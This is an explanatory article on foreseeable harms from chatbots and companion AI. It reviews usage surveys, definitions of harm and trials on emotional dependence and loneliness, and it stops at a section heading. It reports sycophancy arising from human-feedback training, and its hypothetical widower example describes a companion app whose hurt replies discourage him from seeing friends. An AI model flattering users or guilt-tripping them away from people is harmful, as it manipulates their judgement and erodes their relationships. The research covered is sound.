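# Foreseeable near-term harms from chatbots and companion AI

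## Chatbots, companion AI and foreseeable harm

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text. About half of American adults and nearly two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, mostly to look things up or for work and schoolwork. A minority also talk to them about their feelings, or treat them as friends or partners. Researchers, journalists and bereaved families have connected some of these conversations with dependence, delusions, self-harm and suicide. Whether the chatbots caused those outcomes, how often they do so, and whether anyone could have foreseen them are separate questions that require different evidence.

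### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model predicts how a text will continue by assigning a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the model by running it over vast quantities of books, websites and other writing, and adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions move closer to the words that followed. The program picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can bring different replies. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer.

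At this stage the model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers ask people to rate or compare replies, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the chatbot so its replies score higher. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. It optimises for raters' approval, which overlaps with accuracy and the user's interests but is not the same as either. One by-product is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good reason.

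A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations. Companies add memory by saving details from earlier chats and feeding them back in before the next reply, so the chatbot can ask after a user's sister by name. They add a persona by also feeding in a written description of a character, or by training the model further towards a steady tone. Voice features turn the text into speech, with intonation and pauses.

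These additions change what a person perceives without changing the prediction process. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people take coherent, responsive, emotional language as a sign of a mind, and may continue to do so even when they know that a program produced it. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, credited it with understanding on much less evidence. Developers can also encourage this tendency through relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot invites a bond by displaying personality, feeling and personal interest.

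### Why use defines a companion better than marketing

Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are companion apps, which their makers market for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many of the American state bills of 2026 singled out such products. But most people who look for company or comfort from AI seem to use other products. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of teenagers in which ChatGPT was the favourite "companion", at 78 per cent. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people for its *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*, and JCOTS notes that only 5 per cent of those who used AI for emotional support did so with a chatbot marketed for companionship. *AI can be a bridge to care*, from The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent youth suicide, reports that 69 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 24 who used generative AI for their mental health used tools not designed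 for that purpose.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a companion by what it does for the person, regardless of the designer's intention. Its care need only appear real to the person. On this approach, companion AI is any AI system that a person relates to as a friend, partner or confidant, so ChatGPT is companion AI for a user who confides in it but not for one who only wants help with spreadsheets. The marketing label is still somewhat informative. JCOTS also cites a study in which companion apps responded to adolescent mental health emergencies much worse than general chatbots did. But a law or study that relies only on the label will miss most of the people who use AI as a companion.

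### How many people use chatbots this way

Because companion AI is defined here by how people use it, download figures cannot show how many people use it. Researchers have to survey people, and the results depend heavily on the question asked. Surveys of American adults in the first half of 2026 put the share who use AI as a companion anywhere from 4 to 35 per cent.

The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which asked chatbot users whether they ever used one "for emotional support or advice" and, separately, "for companionship". One adult in ten said yes to support and one in 25 to companionship. (JCOTS gives a combined figure of 14 per cent, which would count twice anyone who does both.) Use for support is more common among adults under 30, at one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under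 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, used a much broader category. Its 27 per cent figure includes entertainment and relationship advice as well as romantic conversation, according to Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*. The 35 per cent figure in Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is less credible as a measure of companion apps proper, since Gottfried and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of adults use Character.AI, one of the best known. Some of Verasight's respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT. Pew's figures are the safest guide to adults who would say they are seeking support or company, because its wording is narrow and its sample is large.

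Headline figures differ even more for teenagers. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that wants under-18s kept off such products, defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), which quotes the definition, this could include ChatGPT and Claude. Only 12 per cent in the Common Sense survey used companions for emotional or mental health support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Pew's survey of teenagers, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), also found 12 per cent.

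The figure is higher again when the question is worded more softly. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37 per cent of children who use AI had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which works out at about 32 per cent of all children aged 9 to 17. Only 5 per cent of all the children would take such a problem to a chatbot before any person.

The Jed Foundation (2026) asked students directly about companionship, but only in schools enrolled in its own programmes, so its results are not nationally representative. Surveys about mental health advice produce intermediate figures. PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* reports a RAND survey in which about one in eight people aged 12 to 21 had sought such advice from chatbots in early 2025. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports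 a study in which nearly one in five teenagers and young adults had done so.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents (US) | What the question covered | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Ever use a chatbot | 49% |
| | | | "For emotional support or advice" | 10% |
| | | | "For companionship" | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | 18–22 May 2026 | 4,031 adults who use the internet | Personal, emotional or social use, including entertainment | 27% |
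| Verasight | May 2026 | 1,000 adults | Ever used "AI companion apps" | 35% |
| McClain and colleagues | 25 September–9 October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers, 13–17 | Ever use a chatbot | 64% |
| | | | "Get emotional support or advice" | 12% |
| | | | "Casual conversation" | 16% |
| Common Sense Media | 18–26 March 2026 | 1,204 children, 9–17 | Have used a chatbot | 67% |
| | | | "Discussing your feelings or personal problems" (any AI) | about 32% |
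| Common Sense Media | April–May 2025 | 1,060 teenagers, 13–17 | Have used "AI companions" | nearly 3 in 4 |
| The Jed Foundation | October 2025–April 2026 | More than 5,500 students in its programmes | Talk to AI for companionship | more than 1 in 10 |

### Harm as two comparisons

Calling something a harm means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. For Knox and colleagues, an AI companion harms a person if they end up worse off overall than they would have been either if the companion did not exist or if its makers had designed it more responsibly.

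The two comparisons can disagree. Imagine a widower who would rate his life at 5 out of 10 without any chatbot. He starts using a companion app and enjoys his evenings more, but its replies sound hurt whenever he mentions going out, and he starts turning down invitations. He now rates his life at 6. If the same app didn't give those hurt replies, he would have kept his friends and rated his life at 8. He is one point better off than with no app but two points worse off than with the better app, which is enough for harm by the definition of Knox and colleagues.

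Knox and colleagues say that a failure to benefit is not a harm. The widower's case arguably still counts as harm, rather than just a smaller benefit than he could have had, because the wounded replies made him lose outings he already had. It would be much harder to decide whether an app that merely lacked a feature for encouraging outings did harm, and the definition does not clearly separate the two cases. The judgment also depends on which better design the app is compared with. Every product does harm compared with a perfect companion, so the alternative has to be realistic.

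If he would instead be at 7 with no app, and at 6 with this app or any version a company could feasibly build, redesign would achieve nothing. The remedy would be for him not to use the app. Much of the argument over companion AI is about which of these cases is the common one.

Chatbots can leave people worse off in several ways. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it. Displacement means that chatbot use replaces time or contact with people. Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, without giving reasons. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's attachment, trust, age or distress. Each of these can occur without harm. For example, a person may be better off if time with a chatbot replaces time spent quarrelling.

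### Foreseeable, plausible, likely, demonstrated

A harm is foreseeable if someone could have described its causal path from knowledge available before it happened. The legal test is narrower. Knox and colleagues recall that many children were distressed when their Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s, died from neglect. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that people might grow attached to a companion app because it responds to them, then grieve when the company shuts it down.

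Describing such a path makes the harm plausible if each step has a credible mechanism, but it doesn't establish how many people will go through every step. A harm is likely when evidence about how often each step occurs gives good reason to expect the harm in ordinary use. It is demonstrated when observation shows that it happened and that the system caused it. Knox and colleagues present most of their causal claims as plausible hypotheses for others to test. JCOTS likewise finds little evidence so far of population-wide causal links between design features and emotional harm.

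A demonstrated harm can be rare and still matter. If one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, that is roughly 26 million people. An injury that affected one in ten thousand of them would harm about 2,600 people, and ordinary surveys and experiments would be too small to detect it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can observe how the widower's life would have gone without the chatbot, or with a better-designed one. Researchers can best approximate these comparisons with randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the conditions. A trial that gives some people a chatbot and others none estimates the effect of having one, while a trial of two versions estimates the effect of changing the design. It is easy to cite one kind of trial in an argument that needs the other.

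Trials also tend to be short, and results can depend on how long a trial runs. JCOTS describes a study of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions in which depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months. Researchers also cannot ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expect to harm them.

Surveys reach more people over longer periods than experiments do, but researchers don't assign participants' AI use. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54 per cent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33 per cent of those who used it less than monthly or never. Loneliness may lead children to use AI, using AI may make them lonelier, or something else may cause both. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, gives the same warning about its data in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens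 and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Surveying the same people repeatedly can establish which changed first, which narrows the possibilities, but a bereavement between two rounds could still increase both loneliness and AI use.

An app audit examines the product rather than the people who use it. Researchers pose as users, or use simulated users (language models playing a person), and record the chatbot's replies. This gives strong evidence of how the chatbot behaves in the situations tested, but not of how its replies affect people. The evidence also goes out of date quickly because companies keep changing their models.

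Company usage data come from real conversations, sometimes millions of them, so they do not depend on anyone's memory or candour. They are the best source on how often something happens in chats, but they contain almost nothing about the user's life outside the chat, and the company decides what to release.

Clinical case reports and legal complaints both concern individuals, and people often cite them together, but they deserve different degrees of trust. In a case report, a clinician describes a patient, ideally including the order of events and other possible explanations, such as earlier illness, drugs or lack of sleep. One good report can establish that a sequence of events occurs, but not how often it occurs or what would have happened without the chatbot. A complaint presents one side's allegations to a court. It may quote chat logs or internal documents that researchers would never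 otherwise see, but lawyers choose the quotations, and the claims about cause remain allegations until a court has tested them.

Trials and surveys usually report their results as standardised effect sizes, so that readers can compare studies that use different questionnaires. The most common is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If a control group averages 40 on a loneliness scale, a chatbot group averages 42, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is (42 − 40) / 10 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Surveys often report a standardised coefficient instead. A coefficient of 0.2 means that people whose chatbot use is one standard deviation higher score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations higher on loneliness.

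Most people would notice little from an effect of 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the chatbot group would be lonelier than the control group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The proportional difference is larger at the extremes. If severe loneliness begins at 60 on this scale, 23 people in every thousand would pass that mark in the control group and 36 in the chatbot group, an increase of more than half.

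## Emotional dependence on chatbots

A person can use a chatbot often without depending on it. Someone who talks to one every evening may just enjoy it, and might not mind much if the service closed. Anyone trying to detect emotional dependence has to distinguish needing the chatbot from enjoying it.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists use "liking" for the pleasure an experience gives and "wanting" for the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two normally rise and fall together, but people can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy, such as a social media feed that stopped being entertaining long ago. When wanting grows while liking fades, discomfort at being without the thing is a likelier reason for returning to it than pleasure. Researchers who study drugs and gambling therefore treat this pattern as a sign of dependence.

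Growing attachment and fading enjoyment aren't enough to show that a relationship with a chatbot is unhealthy. The excitement of a marriage usually wears off while the attachment deepens, and few people would call that unhealthy if both partners benefit. A fair test therefore also has to measure whether the person benefits. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked liking, wanting and wellbeing over a month of conversations with chatbots they had made warmer or colder.

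### Setting the strength of relationship-seeking

Instructing a chatbot to be friendly is a poor way to run such an experiment, because a participant can simply tell it to stop. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute, altered the model's internal calculations instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

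h′ = h + λv

h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. A positive λ makes the replies more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes them more formal and detached, and a λ of zero leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

To find v, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. They then adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made detached replies more likely. The chatbot was Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly downloadable model. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated how relationship-seeking its replies were, and the ratings rose linearly with λ. The replies stayed coherent, and the steered model kept its manner even when told in test messages to change it.

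As a side effect, the vector raised the model's sycophancy score from 37 to 89 per cent over a slightly wider range of doses than the main trial used. Some of the effects described below may therefore be responses to flattery, which the trial cannot fully separate from the vector's intended effect.

### What a month of conversations did

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions roughly a month later. People were not randomly assigned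 between the two studies, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are weaker evidence than comparisons within the month-long trial.

Liking changed roughly as the theory predicts. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the detached ones on a scale of 0 to 100. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions then fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the detached versions rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points per session. Over the 19 sessions after the first, it shrank by 62 per cent, to 4.16 points.

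"Fading" slightly overstates the change. The warm chatbots lost only about three points out of a hundred in a month, and more than half of the narrowing in the gap came from people growing fonder of the detached ones. Helpfulness ratings showed no such change, and people did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. The researchers measured separation distress by asking participants each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Users of relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher than users of detached versions. Distress grew by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster among users of relationship-seeking versions. Participants also felt less and less understood by the chatbot, again with a steeper change among users of relationship-seeking versions.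 These users ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye. After a month of contact, 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28 per cent of the single-session group did so. A fair amount of this is therefore ordinary politeness, but the month of contact seems to have made people more likely to say goodbye.

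The effect of warmth did not keep rising with the dose. Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate λ of about 0.5 and fell back at full strength. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

with b₁ positive and the other two coefficients negative. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 10, −4 and −6. At λ = 0.5 the outcome is then 5 − 1 − 0.75 = 3.25 points above the default, and at λ = 1 it is 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 points above it. A chatbot that gushes, or claims to have lived through things, seems to put people off.

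Commercial models are close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased from year to year. The median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28.

By the end of the study, the participants' wellbeing had hardly changed. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing into scores for emotional and social health. Compared with detached versions of the chatbot, relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero. People did feel a little better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

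For some outcomes, the topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed their emotional lives came to rely on the chatbot almost 9 points more than those who discussed politics, while the chatbot's warmth made a difference of less than 3 points. They also finished with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, which suggests that they had missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions made almost no difference to attachment.

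### How much dependence the trial found

Kirk and colleagues also tracked changes in each participant. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23 per cent of them, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependence is forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a detached one, one more will show this pattern. This "number needed to harm" of 23 corresponds to a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. The number fell to 11, a difference of about 9 points, when they compared emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to political conversations with a detached one.

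The 4.3-point difference and the reported odds ratio of 1.28 together imply that about 25 per cent of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, compared with about 21 per cent of people with cold ones. The researchers classified people by whether their two lines sloped up or down, and a gentle slope counted as much as a steep one, so the 21 per cent figure does not mean that one person in five became dependent on a deliberately distant program by discussing subjects such as tax policy with it. The increase in separation distress also came mostly in the last week, when "finished this week" meant a permanent end.

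Participants in this trial could not develop a heavy habit. They had 20 sessions of five to ten minutes, a total of between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes over the month, and the researchers paid them for that time. The trial gives good evidence that a design choice shifts attachment slightly toward dependence, on average. Learning about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day requires studies that let users decide how much to talk.

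### Heavy users of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions for 28 days. Each condition combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

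The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to spend more time talking with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to report more dependence and problematic use. These links were small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06.

This is weak evidence that heavy use causes dependence, because the study randomly assigned only the mode and the type of conversation. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot. As in a survey, people who already felt a need for the chatbot may have spent longer with it, and a bad month could have increased both their use and their dependence. Adjusting for how people felt on the first day helps account for differences that existed then, but not for later events, such as a relationship ending in week two.

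The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues' null result applies only to differences between ways of using ChatGPT, not to the effect of using it at all. Across all nine conditions, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by an overlapping team, describes heavy users outside the laboratory. The researchers analysed more than three million conversations without any person reading them. A language model answered set questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot had used a pet name or whether the user seemed to depend on it for emotional support. The researchers also compared a random sample of people who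 used ChatGPT's voice feature with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that feature on at least one day.

Most people in both groups used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral, practical way. A small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and the classifiers flagged power users' conversations more often. In both the usage data and the trial, very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. But the two groups gave broadly similar answers in a survey of 4,076 people. Power users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to feel distress when its voice or personality changed, and only a minority in each group saw it as a friend. Heavy use is evidently only a rough indicator of who is attached. The survey may also have missed many of the most relevant users, because it appeared on the website, while the voice feature had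 first launched on phones.

In the 28-day trial, Phang and colleagues reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing than text after they controlled for length of use. This result calls for caution because people chose how long to talk after the researchers had assigned them a mode. If voice leads different kinds of people to talk for longer, then comparing voice and text users with equal hours means comparing different kinds of people, and the benefit of random assignment is lost. The safer finding is that the conditions had no significant effect.

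### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included the missing comparison group. The researchers recruited 183 people online, including Americans, and assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished took part on more than six days a week on average, which the researchers checked using time-stamped screenshots.

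Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the third. People who saw more human qualities in Replika said it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. Their scores on a standard scale of social health showed no corresponding change, so they may differ from other users more in how they judge the experience than in how it affected them.

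Of the trial's results, the follow-up counts most against the view that companion apps are unusually hard to stop using. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 respondents from the Replika group (22 per cent) had kept using the app at all, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62 per cent). Six were still chatting to Replika, and 26 were still playing the word game.

The trial is good evidence that a typical adult who tries a companion app at a researcher's request will not become dependent on it within three weeks. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out such an app themselves. The researchers also measured continued use, not distress at losing the app, and people often continue habits they would not be distressed to lose, such as a daily crossword. The trial was also small, with about 78 people in each group, so it had roughly a one in four chance of detecting an effect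 of 0.2 standard deviations. It had a good chance of detecting only effects more than twice that size.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people talked to general chatbots about personal matters and 60 carried on as usual. Those who talked to chatbots grew more attached to them but no more dependent on them, which fits the Replika result.

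### When dependence disrupts sleep, school and friendships

None of these trials included children. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of research on young people's wellbeing, warns that findings on dependence in adults do not automatically apply to adolescents. The evidence on teenagers is mostly their own testimony.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) examined 318 posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using chatbots for comfort or creative play, and later described lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. Some had quit and come back. A larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), used software to filter 895,600 posts from 260 forums and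 analysed 3,930 that teenagers appeared to have written about relationships with chatbots.

The accounts in the later study show what separates heavy use from harmful dependence. One user was on the app almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. Another knew exams were coming up but kept choosing the chatbot over revision. A third did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher was speaking. Their grades would not have revealed the problem. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Another woke to find the site down and had a panic attack.

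In most of these cases the trouble lies in what the person gave up, and the number of hours is secondary. A teenager who writes stories with a chatbot for two hours after finishing homework may be using it more than one who loses an hour's sleep to it every night. (Whether chatbots generally take time away from other people is a question about displacement, which needs different evidence.)

Posts like these cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers in the 2025 study searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so they were bound to find people who felt out of control. In both studies, a language model judged which writers were teenagers, and nobody verified their ages. The quotations in the 2026 study are paraphrased to protect the writers. Above all, each post gives only one person's view of cause and effect. A teenager who is already depressed may sleep badly,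 fall behind and turn to a chatbot, then blame the chatbot for these problems.

Teenagers in the 2025 study also described why they stopped. Some recognised the harm, some became busier with friends or activities offline, and some gave up in frustration when the company restricted the app. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Some users may have welcomed the push to stop, but a teenager in the 2026 study complained that an age restriction had removed something that helped them manage their mental health.

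### Grief when a companion changes or disappears

Companies have several times changed chatbots that people were attached to, and the reactions show how strong some of these bonds are. In early 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay from the app, and many users felt that their partner had suddenly turned cold. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Users attached to GPT-4o's personality protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers but later retired it. One user in the 2026 study by Namvarpour and colleagues compared an update to an unwanted breakup, and another considered a changed character dead.

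*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises research in which De Freitas and others compared Reddit posts from before and after the changes to Replika and ChatGPT. Sadness and signs of poor mental health increased after both changes, and more so after Replika's. People who had described the chatbot as an attachment figure were the most likely to express distress and a longing to have it back. The larger increase after Replika's change does not quite show that bonds with companion apps are deeper than bonds with ChatGPT, because Replika's users lost a sexual and romantic side of the relationship, while ChatGPT's users got a new model with a different manner.

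The same team asked active Replika users to imagine losing various things. The users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology on the list, including a favourite app, a car and a game character. They expected to mourn only a pet more. They also felt closer to their companion than to a close friend. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about.

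De Freitas treats distress at separation as one of four marks of attachment, along with staying close to the companion, turning to it for comfort, and gaining the confidence to get on with the rest of life. On this view, people can be expected to grieve the loss of something that did them good. Grief for a dog, for example, is no evidence that the dog was bad for its owner. This is a fair objection to counting all separation distress as a symptom, and it applies to some of the distress that Kirk and colleagues measured.

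The grief is a harm regardless of how valuable the bond was, and the company has some control over how severe it is. A company can replace a companion's personality overnight, which people who love a dog do not usually have to face. It could feasibly warn users, leave the old version available for a while and let them keep their conversations. Keeping the conversations may not be enough, though. One user told the forum that they could rebuild the character on another service, but that it would not feel like the same companion.

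### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Teenagers on Reddit often call themselves addicted to chatbots. In a 2025 study, Namvarpour and colleagues sorted their posts using six components of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. These components are a reasonable test of whether "addicted" is the right word, provided they are applied to evidence from trials as well as users' own accounts.

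| Component | What it means | Evidence for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | Some teenagers report it, even during lessons |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | Kirk and colleagues found a small lift in mood, which shrank over the month |
| Tolerance | The person needs more for the same effect | Some teenagers report it; in the trial appeal faded, but the strongest dose put people off |
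| Withdrawal | Being without it causes distress | Sadness at the end of a trial; panic at an outage; grief after updates |
| Conflict | It damages other activities or relationships | Teenagers report lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and strained friendships |
| Relapse | The person stops, then returns to the old pattern | Some teenagers report it; most people in the Replika trial simply stopped |

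The word "addiction" fits ordinary chatbot users badly. Kirk and colleagues point out that a larger dose of an addictive substance usually deepens dependence, whereas their most relationship-seeking chatbot was less attractive than a moderate one. Severe addiction also means carrying on despite damage to one's health or livelihood, and people's health was about the same after a month of warm conversations. Arguably, the true dose is hours of use rather than how relationship-seeking the chatbot is, but no trial has yet varied the hours.

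Addiction may be an accurate description for a small number of people. Some of the teenagers' posts closely match standard accounts of losing control, and the fact that the average participant in a paid trial was fine is a poor reason to dismiss them. But no study covered here has established how many people show all six components of addiction together, or examined such people clinically. Questionnaires with items borrowed from substance abuse can also count enthusiasm as a symptom. Someone who thinks about a chatbot often, feels better after using it and misses it on holiday meets a weak version of three components, but may have nothing wrong with them.

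"Emotional dependence" is the better term for most of what researchers have found because it allows for degrees and does not imply a diagnosis. The useful questions for a clinician or parent deciding whether someone needs help are whether the person has tried and failed to cut down, and what they have stopped doing since they started using the chatbot.

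## Loneliness and contact with other people

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less contact with other people than one wants. A chatbot could ease that feeling, or make it worse by taking the place of other people. Someone who spends the evening with a chatbot may have turned down an invitation to do so, or may have had nobody to see.

Researchers have hypothesized that chatbots relieve loneliness by making people feel heard, meaning that they feel understood and responded to with attention and care. Under another hypothesis, called the displacement hypothesis, chatbots make users lonelier by taking up time or meeting needs that would otherwise have brought people together. Both could be true of the same person, because conversations with a chatbot can be comforting at the time and still replace a friendship over a year.

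*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an analysis of audio recordings in which the number of words people spoke each day fell by 28 per cent between 2005 and 2019. That decline came years before ChatGPT existed, so a general drop in conversation is not enough to show that chatbots are displacing human contact. Experiments are a better test, and the early ones favoured the first hypothesis.

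### Short-term relief

In 2023 a team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among people who talked to the chatbot, and by about the same among those who talked to a person. It rose by 5 points among those who sat alone.

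This means the chatbot did as well as a quarter of an hour with a stranger from the same website, which is an easier standard to meet than time with a friend. It is also unclear whether the 54 people who used the chatbot did better than the 37 who watched YouTube videos. Loneliness fell by 3 points in the YouTube group, too little to rule out chance, but the average falls in these two small groups differed by less than 4 points.

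In a longer experiment, people talked to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions. The chats reduced users' average loneliness score from 37 to 31, an effect size of 0.2, but the gap between the groups did not grow during the week. The researchers estimated the control group's average at about 36, so users began each chat about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions as "momentary".

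De Freitas and colleagues tested what relieves loneliness by giving 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. Loneliness fell by almost 9 points with a caring companion, by 2 with a formal assistant, and not at all with a program that would only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People rated how heard they felt at 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively. These ratings accounted for more of the relief than how competent the chatbot seemed. However, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot, not the feeling of being heard, so people whom the chat had cheered up for another reason might have rated the chatbot as a better listener.

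### A chatbot against a stranger

Feeling heard may not be enough to ease loneliness. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, describes a study in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues there compared a very sympathetic chatbot with an ordinary person. They asked 296 first-term students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry.

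Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a person and by about 2 per cent in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students did feel less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. Like the results from Jessie, this suggests that a chatbot can improve someone's mood that day without making them less lonely two weeks later.

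Li suspects that the missing element is the chance to give something back. Students were more likely to return a partner's support when the partner was human. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not isolate it. Unlike Sam, a fellow student can also become a friend, join someone for lunch or introduce them to other people.

The trial does not support the idea that chatbots make people lonelier. Neither does the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, in which loneliness and relationships were no worse among people who used the app than among those who played word games. But a few minutes of chat a day may displace very little contact with other people, especially for those who had not already been relying on a chatbot.

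### Giving up AI for two weeks

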